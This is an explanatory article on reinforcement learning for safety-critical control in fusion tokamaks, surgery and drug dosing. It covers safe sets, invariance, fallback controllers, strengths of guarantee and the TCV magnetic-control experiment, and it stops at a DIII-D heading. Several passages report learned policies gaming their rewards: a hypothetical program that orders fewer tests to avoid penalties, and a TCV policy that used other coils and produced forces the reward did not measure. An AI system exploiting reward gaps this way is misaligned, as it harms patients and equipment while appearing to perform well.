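# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical control: what must be guaranteed in fusion plasma, surgery and patient treatment, and how it is verified

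## What is a learned controller, and what makes a control task safety-critical?

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly takes measurements from a physical system and uses them to choose the next action on that system. A household thermostat is a simple example. Engineers call the physical system the *plant*, whether it is a cooling system, a power grid, a robot arm with the tissue it touches, a fusion plasma or a patient's body. Engineers write the control rule for most controllers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program finds the rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for the results, and shifting towards actions that bring more reward over time.

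A control task is safety-critical when a wrong action can injure someone or damage the plant in a way that later actions cannot repair. A high average reward is weak evidence of safety in such a task, partly because of the mathematics of RL and partly because of where a learned rule comes from.

### The closed loop

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes an automatic treatment device as a sensor that measures something in the patient, an algorithm that compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator, such as an infusion pump, that delivers the therapy. The patient's response changes the next measurement, which closes the loop. Outside disturbances, such as a meal, a second drug or a change of position, also affect the loop. A control textbook from Pearson uses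 the term *open loop* for a controller that does not measure the output it controls. A pump that delivers a fixed rate all night is an example.

The standard closed-loop controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It computes the error $e(t)$, the difference between the target and the measurement, and sets its command as

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

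The first term of a PID controller reacts to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Lund University teaches PID as the most common controller, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes it as dominant in the layer of industrial automation that holds process variables at their targets. All the information a PID controller contains about the system it controls is in what *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, calls "three hand-tuned gains".

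A neural-network controller stores that knowledge in its adjustable numbers. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The conventional design starts from precomputed coil currents, adds separate PID controllers for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current, and usually adds an outer control loop for the plasma's shape. A single network with 266,280 adjustable numbers replaced this design. It takes magnetic and coil-current measurements and the targets as input, and outputs a voltage command for each of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

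An engineer can predict roughly what changing one PID gain will do, but nobody can do the same for one of 266,280 network parameters. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) adds that a directly learned policy usually doesn't handle process constraints explicitly, whereas a controller that optimises against a model does. PID isn't safe by default, since badly chosen gains can make a plant oscillate. Many of the methods in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* combine the two approaches by keeping the PID structure and using learning to tune it.

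### States, actions, rewards and returns

RL describes a control task as a *Markov decision process*. In a hypothetical example, a pump can give a patient zero, one or two units of insulin each hour.

The *state* $s$ is the condition of the plant: here, whether blood glucose is high, in range or dangerously low. The *action* $a$ is the dose. The *reward* $r$ is a number for each hour, say 1 if glucose is in range, 0 if it is high and −10 if it is dangerously low. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Two units when high, one when in range, none when low" is a policy in which all the probabilities are 0 or 1. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards,

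$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the patient is high for one hour and in range for the next two, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. RL searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, meaning the average over everything chance might do.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Glucose alone is not enough to satisfy this assumption, because insulin from an hour ago is still lowering it. The state must therefore also include the insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet responded to, a quantity that FDA suggests manufacturers consider capping. Often a controller cannot measure the full state, and researchers call such problems *partially observable*. The tokamak network, for example,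 has no direct reading of the plasma's shape, only magnetic measurements that depend on it.

### Where a policy comes from

Most RL controllers for machines learn in a simulator. Degrave and colleagues wrote their experimental goals as a reward and ran 5,000 copies of a plasma simulator in parallel, generally for one to three days. Each simulation covered at most one second of simulated time and ended early, with a large negative reward, if the plasma crossed a set limit. They then froze the network and ran it on the machine with no further training. Training in a simulator is cheap and hurts nobody, but the result can vary from one training run to the next. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three RL algorithms on a simulated industrial plant. One learned to switch its commands between extremes, which made the plant overshoot and oscillate. Another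 learned a smooth, efficient policy, but an analysis of 50 training runs found what the paper calls a critical flaw in its reliability.

Medicine rarely has a simulator that anyone would trust to this degree, and trial and error on patients is usually unacceptable. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) calls evaluating a policy on patients "infeasible or even unethical". The alternative is *offline* RL, in which the program learns only from records of what clinicians did and what followed. The program estimates the return of each possible action, and its estimates tend to be too high for actions missing from the records. When it looks for the highest estimate, it therefore tends to choose actions for which there is no evidence, and because it never tries them, nothing corrects the mistake. Fusion has a version of the same problem. Degrave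 and colleagues considered using the archive of past experiments on their tokamak to improve the policy, but they doubted that it was varied enough, and it held little or no data for new plasma shapes.

A policy can also come from *imitation*, in which a network learns to reproduce what an expert did in each situation. *SRT-H* (2025), Johns Hopkins University's system for removing gallbladders, uses imitation learning to train two networks, one that plans the next surgical step and one that generates the robot's movements. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that the system was trained on 17 hours of video of researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers.

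Imitation learning trains a policy to match an expert's behaviour, without the reward or trial and error used in reinforcement learning. Accounts of surgical robots often conflate the two, understandably, since research platforms such as *SurgicAI* (2024) train agents with both. The distinction matters for safety because a method that limits expected harm while maximising reward can't be applied to a policy trained without a reward. An imitation policy also has only the expert's examples to rely on when it reaches a situation the expert never demonstrated.

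### The simulation-to-reality gap

A policy from a simulator has learned the simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and the real decision process, in how the plant responds and in what the sensors report. They separate it from the *performance gap*, which belongs to a particular policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|,$$

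where $J$ is the expected return. The first gap never closes completely. Simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify friction and contact, use parameters that are slightly off, and leave out wear and temperature. The second gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences. It can also be large in a dangerous way, because training rewards whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only thanks to an error in the simulator.

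Because $J$ is an average, two policies can show no performance gap even when one fails more often on the real plant than in simulation but makes up for it with better performance the rest of the time. A small gap is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than of performance.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*. Engineers train the policy across many versions of the simulator and hope that the real world falls within their range, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains. Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current profile at the start of each run and hid them from the network, so that it had to cope with all of them. They also added sensor noise and delays, and steered training away from conditions that they knew the simulator modelled poorly. All of this depends on engineers knowing what to vary and by how much, and they cannot vary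 an effect that nobody has modelled.

A simulator can deserve more trust for some processes than for others, even within one machine. Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, point out that plasma shaping rests on arguably the best-understood physics in a tokamak, whereas simulating turbulence for a single steady condition can take millions of processor-hours. Patients are even harder to simulate, because they differ from one another and one patient's response changes with illness, time of day and other drugs.

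### Why a reward maximiser can do harm

In the insulin pump example, we can compare the undiscounted returns of two policies over a day. A cautious policy keeps glucose in range for 20 hours and a little high for 4, and never lets it fall too low. Its return is 20. A more aggressive policy keeps glucose in range for 22 hours on most days, but on one day in 100 it gives 21 hours in range, 2 high and one dangerously low, for a return of $21 - 10 = 11$. Its expected return is $0.99 \times 22 + 0.01 \times 11 = 21.89$. Because RL maximizes expected return, it will select the aggressive policy.

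Raising the penalty can make the cautious policy score higher, but the penalty needed depends on how rare the harm is, which is usually unknown. In this example, the penalty for a dangerous hour must exceed 199, or 19,999 if the bad day comes once in 10,000 days. Rare harm may also be missing from training. At that rate, 1,000 simulated days would contain no bad day about 90% of the time, and the program cannot learn from a penalty it never receives. Even when the penalty is well chosen, enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. Some methods therefore remove harm from the reward and set a separate limit on it.

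Penalties can also fail to enforce a limit in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a policy, in simulation, to shut a plasma down while keeping eight quantities within limits. The policy had difficulty meeting a strict limit on how fast the plasma's stored energy could change, even when they increased the penalty. They suspect that in some cases no action could have met the limit. An engineer cannot tell from a low reward alone whether the policy was poor or the task was impossible.

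Rewards also leave out things that people care about. Riachi and colleagues describe a reward for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. It does not include length of stay or cost. They also imagine a program that chooses which tests to order and loses reward when results are bad. It could avoid those losses by ordering fewer blood tests, and so never receive the evidence that an infection is getting worse. More careful design helps, but *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) notes that in industrial plants, a better reward score does not ensure a safe or robust controller.

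Finally, a policy's actions affect which states it meets later. A program that misreads one X-ray has no effect on the next, but a pump that gives too much insulin at three o'clock changes the state of the patient it must treat at four. If that state was rare in training, the policy's next dose is more likely to be wrong as well. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that a policy can withstand small errors at each step and still reach an unsafe state as they compound over a long run. They conclude that testing alone cannot rule out such failures. Imitation learning has the same problem, since a robot that drifts slightly off the surgeon's path soon sees things that were not in the videos.

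### What is at stake in four settings

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the plant. In a tokamak, the main danger is a *disruption*, a sudden loss of confinement that subjects the machine to heat and mechanical force. The table compares the tokamak with three other settings. Entries without a cited source are approximate and based on general engineering knowledge.

| Setting | Time scale of control | What can be lost | Is the loss reversible? | Can one practise on the real thing? | Is switching off safe? |
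|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | 0.1 milliseconds between commands for Degrave and colleagues | Months or longer of operation in a pilot plant, according to Wang and colleagues | At best slowly and at high cost | On research machines, yes; Wang and colleagues want as few trial shots as possible on a burning-plasma machine | No; Wang and colleagues treat the ramp-down as a control problem of its own |
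| Surgical robot | Fractions of a second for movement, minutes for a surgical step | Blood, tissue, an organ, a life | Sometimes; a surgeon can repair some injuries | On animal cadavers, as heise online reports | Often for a moment; not during bleeding or with tissue under tension |
| Drug dosing | Hourly or faster in an infusion example from FDA | The patient's health, through too much or too little drug, as FDA warns | Partly; a delivered dose may still be acting | Rarely; Riachi and colleagues call it infeasible or unethical | Not always; FDA describes a pump that continues at a preset level |
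| Power or cooling plant | Minutes for cooling, down to fractions of a second on a grid | Comfort and equipment; on a grid, supply to customers | Usually for comfort, less so for damaged equipment | Within narrow limits | For cooling, often: the fixed schedules that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* covers can take over; for a grid, no |

Switching off a learned controller does not switch off its plant, so it helps only if something else can take over in time. The last column therefore deserves the most attention, since switching the controller off is the first safety measure most people would suggest. Wang and colleagues studied a planned discharge carrying 8.7 million amperes. Before the plasma can end without serious risk, the controller has to bring the current below 2 million amperes, a level at which existing machines have operated safely. For a drug pump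 whose sensor has come loose, FDA's example is a device that alerts the user and keeps delivering at a predetermined rate. The device also has to show how much drug the patient has already received, so that whoever takes over does not dose on top of it.

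## What does it mean to guarantee that a controller does no harm?

No sensor measures harm, so nobody can test or prove "no harm" directly. Engineers replace it with a property they can check. They name each hazard, choose a measurable limit that signals it, combine the limits into a set of harmless states, and specify how the plant must behave over time relative to that set. Each step leaves something out, which a proof of the final property does not cover.

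### From harm to a checkable property

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as too much insulin in the body, too much force on a magnet coil, or a blade close to an artery. A common way to find hazards is to check each of the controller's actions against a list of guide words for how it could go wrong. The list from Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, includes "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For an insulin pump, "more" could mean an overdose, and "early" could mean a dose for a meal that the patient then doesn't eat. A hazard missed at this stage will be missing from every later step.

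The next step is to set a numerical limit. For the pump, this could be a minimum blood glucose of 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a common clinical threshold for low glucose. For a tokamak coil, it is a maximum current, since current heats the coil and produces the force on it. For a surgical robot, a surgeon could mark a forbidden region around the artery on a scan, and the instrument tip would have to stay at least 2 mm outside it.

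These limits are proxies for harm, so a controller can respect them and still cause it. A patient at 75 mg/dL and falling fast may be in more danger than one who is steady at 68, and a sensor under the skin shows changes in blood glucose minutes late. The current limit protects the coil but not the plasma. A robot can keep its tip out of the forbidden region and still tear the artery by pulling on nearby tissue, and the artery may have moved since the scan.

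Fusion has a documented case of an inadequate proxy for safety. Tall, narrow plasmas perform better but are unstable: once one drifts up or down, it accelerates away unless coils push it back. Researchers often rate a control system by the largest sudden displacement it can correct, as a fraction of the plasma's minor radius (half its width). Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak*, cite a comparison across machines in which 2% means certain loss of control, 4% is marginal, above 5% is "safe" and above 10% is "robust". Their simulations of SPARC, a tokamak from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, gave 6–7%. But a plasma displaced that far would probably touch the wall on its way back, and at full power the wall materials can't withstand that contact. They therefore based the design on a stricter test, in which the plasma must return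 to the centre while staying at least 1 cm from the wall.

With limits chosen, an engineer can write down the *safe set* $S$, the set of plant states that count as harmless. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express each limit as a function $\varphi_i$ of the state $x$ that is non-negative when the limit holds:

$$S = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, M\}.$$

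For glucose $G$, coil current $I$ and an instrument tip at distance $D$ from the forbidden region, the functions are $G - 70$, $I_{\max} - |I|$ and $D - 2$. This step ignores how severe a violation is, so glucose values of 69 and 20 are treated alike, as outside the set.

The last step is a statement about trajectories, the sequences of states that the plant passes through. In the form that Marzari and colleagues give, no trajectory that begins in a set of starting states $X_0$ may ever leave the safe set:

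$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall t \ge 0:\quad x_t \in S.$$

A rule about single decisions is much weaker than a statement about the whole trajectory. An insulin pump could obey "give no insulin when glucose is below 80" at every step, and the patient's glucose could still fall too low because of a dose given when it was 150. But the trajectory statement covers only the starting states in $X_0$, and checking it only at the controller's time steps can miss a violation between them. Some verification methods avoid missing these violations by bounding every state that the plant could visit between decisions.

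### Within the limits and already lost

A car 20 metres from a wall has not hit anything. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second whatever the driver does. In general, a car at distance $d$ and speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$ can avoid the wall only if

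$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle.

Insulin works similarly, because a pump can withhold insulin but can't take any back. Suppose that one unit eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, leaving aside the effect of food. A patient at 110 mg/dL with 1.5 units still to act is well above the 70 mg/dL limit but on the way to 50. If $G$ is the patient's current glucose and $B$ is the number of units yet to act, the pump must keep $G - 40B \ge 70$, rather than just $G \ge 70$. This boundary depends on the actions available, so a device that could also deliver a hormone to raise glucose could let the patient come closer to the limit.

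So the controller has to defend a smaller set than the set of harmless states. Control theorists ask for a subset $C$ of $S$ with the property of *invariance*, which means that a plant that starts in the set never leaves it under the controller:

$$x(0) \in C \implies x(t) \in C \quad \forall t \ge 0.$$

The *viability kernel* is the largest subset of $S$ that some physically possible controller can keep invariant. For the car, it is the set of all states that satisfy the braking inequality. Terminology varies. Hobbs and colleagues call $S$ the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for $C$.

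Lowering the limit on coil current to protect a control coil can leave the controller unable to save some plasmas. Nelson and colleagues simulated a family of SPARC plasmas, each displaced by 2.85 cm, with the control coils capped at 550 volts, and tried three current limits. With a limit of 20,000 or 25,000 amperes, the controller recovered every plasma. With 15,000 amperes, it lost several of the most unstable ones. The voltage limit matters too, because voltage determines how quickly current can build up. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) reports that, in simulations of a different tokamak design with coils outside the vessel, a 500-volt limit caused loss of control once the instability's initial growth rate exceeded roughly 10 per second.

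Blocking actions whose immediate result is unsafe isn't enough, because an action may make a violation unavoidable many steps before it happens. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the "losing set", the states from which a violation is unavoidable. It adds that computing this set exactly can be intractable, and that no algorithm can do it in every case for sufficiently general systems with both continuous motion and discrete switching.

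Engineers have two ways around this. They can find a smaller set that they can prove invariant, but this forbids some states that would have been safe. Or they can look only a fixed number of steps ahead, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with a finite-horizon version of the viability kernel. This is easier, but it can miss a failure that becomes unavoidable just beyond the horizon.

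### What a fallback controller must achieve

Switching off a learned policy doesn't switch off the plant it controls, so a *fallback controller*, which is a simpler, trusted controller or a shutdown sequence, has to take over when the policy fails. In the final SPARC design, a vertical displacement of the nominal plasma grows exponentially at about 91 per second if nothing opposes it. At that rate, a 1 cm displacement reaches 3.5 cm in about 14 milliseconds, which is roughly the largest displacement the coils could recover from in Nelson and colleagues' baseline simulation. An insulin pump that stops can't cause a new overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill. A surgical robot arm that freezes holds the blade still, but the patient's breathing can still move tissue against it.

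Hobbs and colleagues state what a fallback has to do. Let $\phi_b(t; x)$ be the state that the plant reaches from $x$ after the fallback has been in control for time $t$. The fallback can safely take over at $x$ if

$$\phi_b(t; x) \in S \ \text{ for all } t \in [0, T] \quad \text{and} \quad \phi_b(T; x) \in C_b,$$

where $C_b$ is an invariant part of the safe set that the fallback can hold indefinitely. The plant must stay harmless during the takeover, and it must end up somewhere it can remain. A car can stop. An aeroplane can't, so its $C_b$ might be a circular holding pattern, and a spacecraft's might be a set of orbits that keep clear of other craft. A drug pump may have no such resting place, because no fixed rate suits a patient through every meal and illness. Its fallback then needs to keep the patient safe for long enough that a person can take over, and the manufacturer has to say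 how long that is.

The switch has to happen while the condition still holds, early enough to allow for the time it takes to notice the fault and act on it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a US Air Force F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If the system had acted a few seconds later, it might have been too late for any manoeuvre to prevent a crash.

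A fallback also can't depend on the part that has failed. If the glucose sensor comes loose, a simpler controller that uses the same sensor has the same problem as the learned one. The fallback doesn't need to perform well, though. It can abandon the experiment or leave glucose a little high, and these modest requirements make it simple enough to verify.

### Four strengths of guarantee

Even with a well-chosen set, "the plant stays in it" can mean several things. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the plant is outside the safe set at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A *budget on expected cost* limits the average number of violations in a run of $T$ steps:

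$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d.$$

A decision problem that maximises reward under such a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*, for which researchers have developed many training algorithms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this one of the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so similar methods can handle both. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places it in the lowest of three levels of safety, in which the controller is only encouraged to respect its limits.

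A budget for the average number of violations per run doesn't distinguish brief violations in many runs from prolonged ones in a few. Suppose the budget is 0.1 violations per run. A policy that breaks the safety limit once in each of 10% of runs meets it exactly, since $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. So does a policy that breaks the limit ten times in each of 1% of runs, since $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. If a run is a day and a step is an hour, the first policy causes one hour of low glucose in one patient in ten, and the second causes ten hours in one patient in a hundred, which could be fatal. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint is of this kind and doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the budget. The probability in its safety theorem is the probability that all the policies tried during learning meet the *average* budget, not the share of runs that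 are safe.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr\left(x_t \notin S \text{ for some } t \le T\right) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the policy with ten violations in 1% of runs passes and the one with single violations in 10% of runs fails. A chance constraint therefore doesn't limit how bad a run with violations can be. The chance of any violation can't exceed the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a small enough budget for expected violations implies a chance constraint. For example, a budget of 0.01 ensures that at most 1% of runs contain a violation. The substitution is conservative, since it would also reject the policy with ten violations in 1% of runs, which satisfies the chance constraint.

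It matters a great deal whether the probability is per run or per step. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level of safety per step, so that each limit holds with at least a given probability at each time. Suppose the risk is 0.0001 at each step and the steps are independent. Over 1,000 steps the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. For a pump that decides once an hour, 1,000 steps is six weeks. For the tokamak network of Degrave and colleagues, it is a tenth of a second, and after a full second the figure would be 63%. Real steps are not independent, and without that assumption the same per-step risk is compatible with anything from 0.01% over the 1,000 steps, if all the violations fall in the same runs, to 10%, if no run has more than one.

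Averaging over time hides violations in the same way. A policy that leaves the safe set for one step in every 1,000-step run is inside it 99.9% of the time, yet every run contains a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces chance constraints with cumulative constraints of this type so that standard RL algorithms can optimise them, and states that meeting these is necessary but not sufficient for safety. It recovers the original guarantee up to a chosen time horizon by tightening the cumulative constraint enough.

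A *worst-case invariant* drops probability altogether. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) requires that a plant that starts in $C$ stays there for all time and for every disturbance $w$ in an allowed set $W$:

$$x(0) \in C \implies x(t) \in C \quad \forall t \ge 0,\ \forall w(t) \in W.$$

Both example policies fail this test. The difficulty for the engineer is choosing $W$. If $W$ is too small, a real disturbance can fall outside it and the guarantee no longer applies, but if $W$ is too large, $C$ shrinks and may even be empty. For example, if a pump must allow for a patient skipping every meal and running a marathon, there may be no acceptable dose.

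*Stability* and *recovery* concern where the plant ends up. A stable plant stays close to a target state $x^*$ if it starts close enough, and an asymptotically stable one also converges to it, $x(t) \to x^*$. A recovery guarantee promises that from any state in a set $R$ the plant gets back to $C$ within some time $T_R$ and stays there:

$$x(0) \in R \implies x(t) \in C \quad \forall t \ge T_R.$$

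This guarantee is useful when nobody can prevent every excursion, as after a large meal. By itself, it still allows harm before the system recovers, as when the SPARC plasma touches the wall and then comes back.

Stability can, however, supply a proof of invariance. Hobbs and colleagues consider a damped spring with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, which obey $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1 - x_2$, and require both to stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

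$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

Differentiating $V$ along the motion gives $\dot{V} = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at rest. Since $V$ can only fall, a spring that starts with $V \le 1$ never reaches a state with $V > 1$. The region $V \le 1$ is therefore invariant, and it is safe because it is an ellipse inside the permitted square. A function like $V$ is called a *Lyapunov function*. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, and the proof does not cover starting states in the rest of the square.

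### Failure rates in functional safety

None of these formulas determines how small $\delta$ should be. Industries that already protect people with automatic equipment set numerical limits on a related quantity, how often the protection itself may fail. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) for a *safety function*, a protective action such as closing a valve when pressure is too high. SIL 4 is the strictest.

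| Level | Low demand: average probability of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* reproduces the rule for choosing a column. Low demand means the function is needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as engineers test it.

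This distinction matters when a protective function backs up a learned controller. If the controller pushes the plant to its limit once a year, a SIL 2 shutdown function will fail when needed about once every 100 to 1,000 years. If the controller does so every week, the same failure probability means a failure every 2 to 19 years, and the function belongs in the high-demand column. A policy that routinely relies on its fallback therefore reduces the protection the fallback was meant to provide.

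The hourly figures also give a sense of scale, although they count dangerous failures of a safety function, not violations by a policy. For a pump that acts once an hour, a risk of 0.0001 per step is ten times the loosest rate in the table. For a controller that issues 10,000 commands a second, the loosest rate corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ per command. Hobbs and colleagues cite a comparable standard in commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means about once in a billion flight hours.

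For each SIL, the standard sets requirements for how engineers develop the function as well as a failure rate. The rates in the table describe only how reliably the function acts, so a function can meet them even if the manufacturer has chosen the wrong glucose floor for it to enforce.

### What every guarantee assumes

Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can be derived only from the assumptions made in formulating the problem. For a controller, these assumptions are about the plant model, the range of conditions, and the sensors.

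Small omissions from a plant model can matter a lot. When Nelson and colleagues modelled SPARC's control coils in three dimensions, they found that currents induced in the metal supports cut the coils' magnetic effect on the plasma by almost half in the first 5 milliseconds. A guarantee computed without the supports would have been based on nearly twice the coils' actual effect during that time. The designers added insulating layers to break up the currents.

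A model that is accurate at the start of a run can also become outdated during it. In one simulation in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, the plasma changed over about 89 control cycles while the controller still relied on its initial approximation, so its corrections became steadily less accurate while it was running out of voltage. The simulations also show that an operating range has to cover combinations of faults, because lower voltage, a longer delay and a slower power supply may each be tolerable alone but can remove the margin together.

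Brunke and colleagues assume direct, if noisy, measurements of the state throughout their review, and Nelson and colleagues' controller received the plasma's true position. An insulin pump relies on a glucose sensor that can be biased or come off. Suppose the sensor reads 25 mg/dL too high. At a reading of 110 with one unit of insulin still to act, the pump calculates that glucose will settle at 70, but it will actually fall to 45. If the manufacturer knows that the error never exceeds 25, it can require $G_{\text{measured}} - 25 - 40B \ge 70$ instead. At the same reading, this rule allows at most 0.375 units to be outstanding, where the original allowed one, so the patient will spend more time with high glucose. A margin like this doesn't help once the sensor has come off. The device therefore also needs a way to detect that the error may exceed the assumed limit, such as a second sensor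 or a check for implausible readings, and a fallback that works without the measurement.

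## What has reinforcement learning done in fusion machines, and what protected them?

Controllers trained with reinforcement learning, or plans it produced in advance, have run on at least three tokamaks: TCV in Switzerland, DIII-D in the United States and EXL-50U in China. None of the teams proved that the plasma would stay within safe limits. They relied on conventional controllers, caps on the actuators and human supervision. They also relied on the fact that a research tokamak usually survives a control failure, which a power plant might not.

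### What a tokamak controller has to prevent

In a tokamak, coils around the ring-shaped plasma and a strong electric current within it produce magnetic field lines that spiral around the ring. The hot particles follow these lines and so mostly stay off the walls. Other coils push and pull on the plasma to set its position and the shape of its cross-section. *Magnetic control* means choosing the voltages on these coils. Each run, or *shot*, has a ramp-up of the plasma current, a steady phase called the flat-top, and a ramp-down.

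Several problems can end in a disruption. In a *vertical displacement event*, the coils fail to hold a tall plasma in place, and it can hit the wall while still carrying a large current. In a *tearing mode*, field lines inside the plasma break and rejoin into closed structures called magnetic islands, which let heat escape. A plasma can also become too dense, or carry too much current for its magnetic field. Physicists track whether the current is too high with the *safety factor* $q$, the number of times a field line goes round the ring the long way for each turn the short way. Low values of $q$ at the plasma's edge are dangerous.

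If a pilot plant lost three months to each disruption, in line with the estimate from Wang and colleagues, two a year would halve its output. Operators can soften a disruption by injecting a large amount of gas, but this still puts considerable stress on the machine, so they do it only as a last resort. The mechanical load and the risk from runaway electrons, which can damage the wall, grow with the plasma current, so when a disruption threatens, a controller first tries to lower the current.

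Existing machines disrupt far more often than a power plant could accept. At the Joint European Torus (JET), raising the current by about 15% increased the share of shots that disrupted from roughly 20% to 50%, according to *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025). On EXL-50U, 95 of 251 recent shots disrupted, and *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77% of these disruptions to vertical displacement.

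### Magnetic control on TCV

Degrave and colleagues were the first to put a learned magnetic controller on a tokamak. Their simulator computes the plasma shape at which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure, along with the currents in the coils and the vessel. It does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, so they randomised the plasma's properties during training to compensate.

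The reward combined many objectives. For each one, such as the plasma current or the distance between the plasma's edge and 32 target points, the program converted the error into a score between 0 and 1. It then combined the scores, giving the worst ones extra weight so that a very accurate current could not easily make up for a badly wrong shape. A perfect second of control earned 100 points. A simulated run ended early if it crossed certain limits, including those on coil currents and the edge safety factor. The network learned to avoid crossing these limits because doing so was penalized in training, but nothing in the network enforces them on the machine.

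The deployed network had to compute each command within 50 microseconds, so it had to be small. In training, the team paired it with a *critic*, a larger network that never ran on the machine. The critic kept a memory of earlier measurements and learned to evaluate the small network's actions by predicting future reward.

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the learned policy after a fixed time. In the basic test, the policy took over at 87 milliseconds, raised the current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and then lowered the current to 70,000 amperes. The typical error was 620 amperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape, against goals of 5,000 amperes and 2 cm. Other policies produced shapes of research interest, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The hardest plasma to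 stabilize was 1.9 times as tall as it was wide. A vertical displacement in it would grow at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, or about 15% in the 0.1 milliseconds between commands.

The team observed a side effect that matters more for safety than these results. TCV has two sets of central coils that drive the plasma current. When the reward didn't favor similar currents in both sets, the algorithm tended to use other nearby coils to reproduce the effect of one set. This worked, but it put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The reward didn't measure these forces, so a policy could produce them and still get a high score. The researchers then added a term that favored similar currents.

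Degrave and colleagues write that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They say a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions should have a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock (an automatic cut-off).

### Avoiding tearing modes on DIII-D

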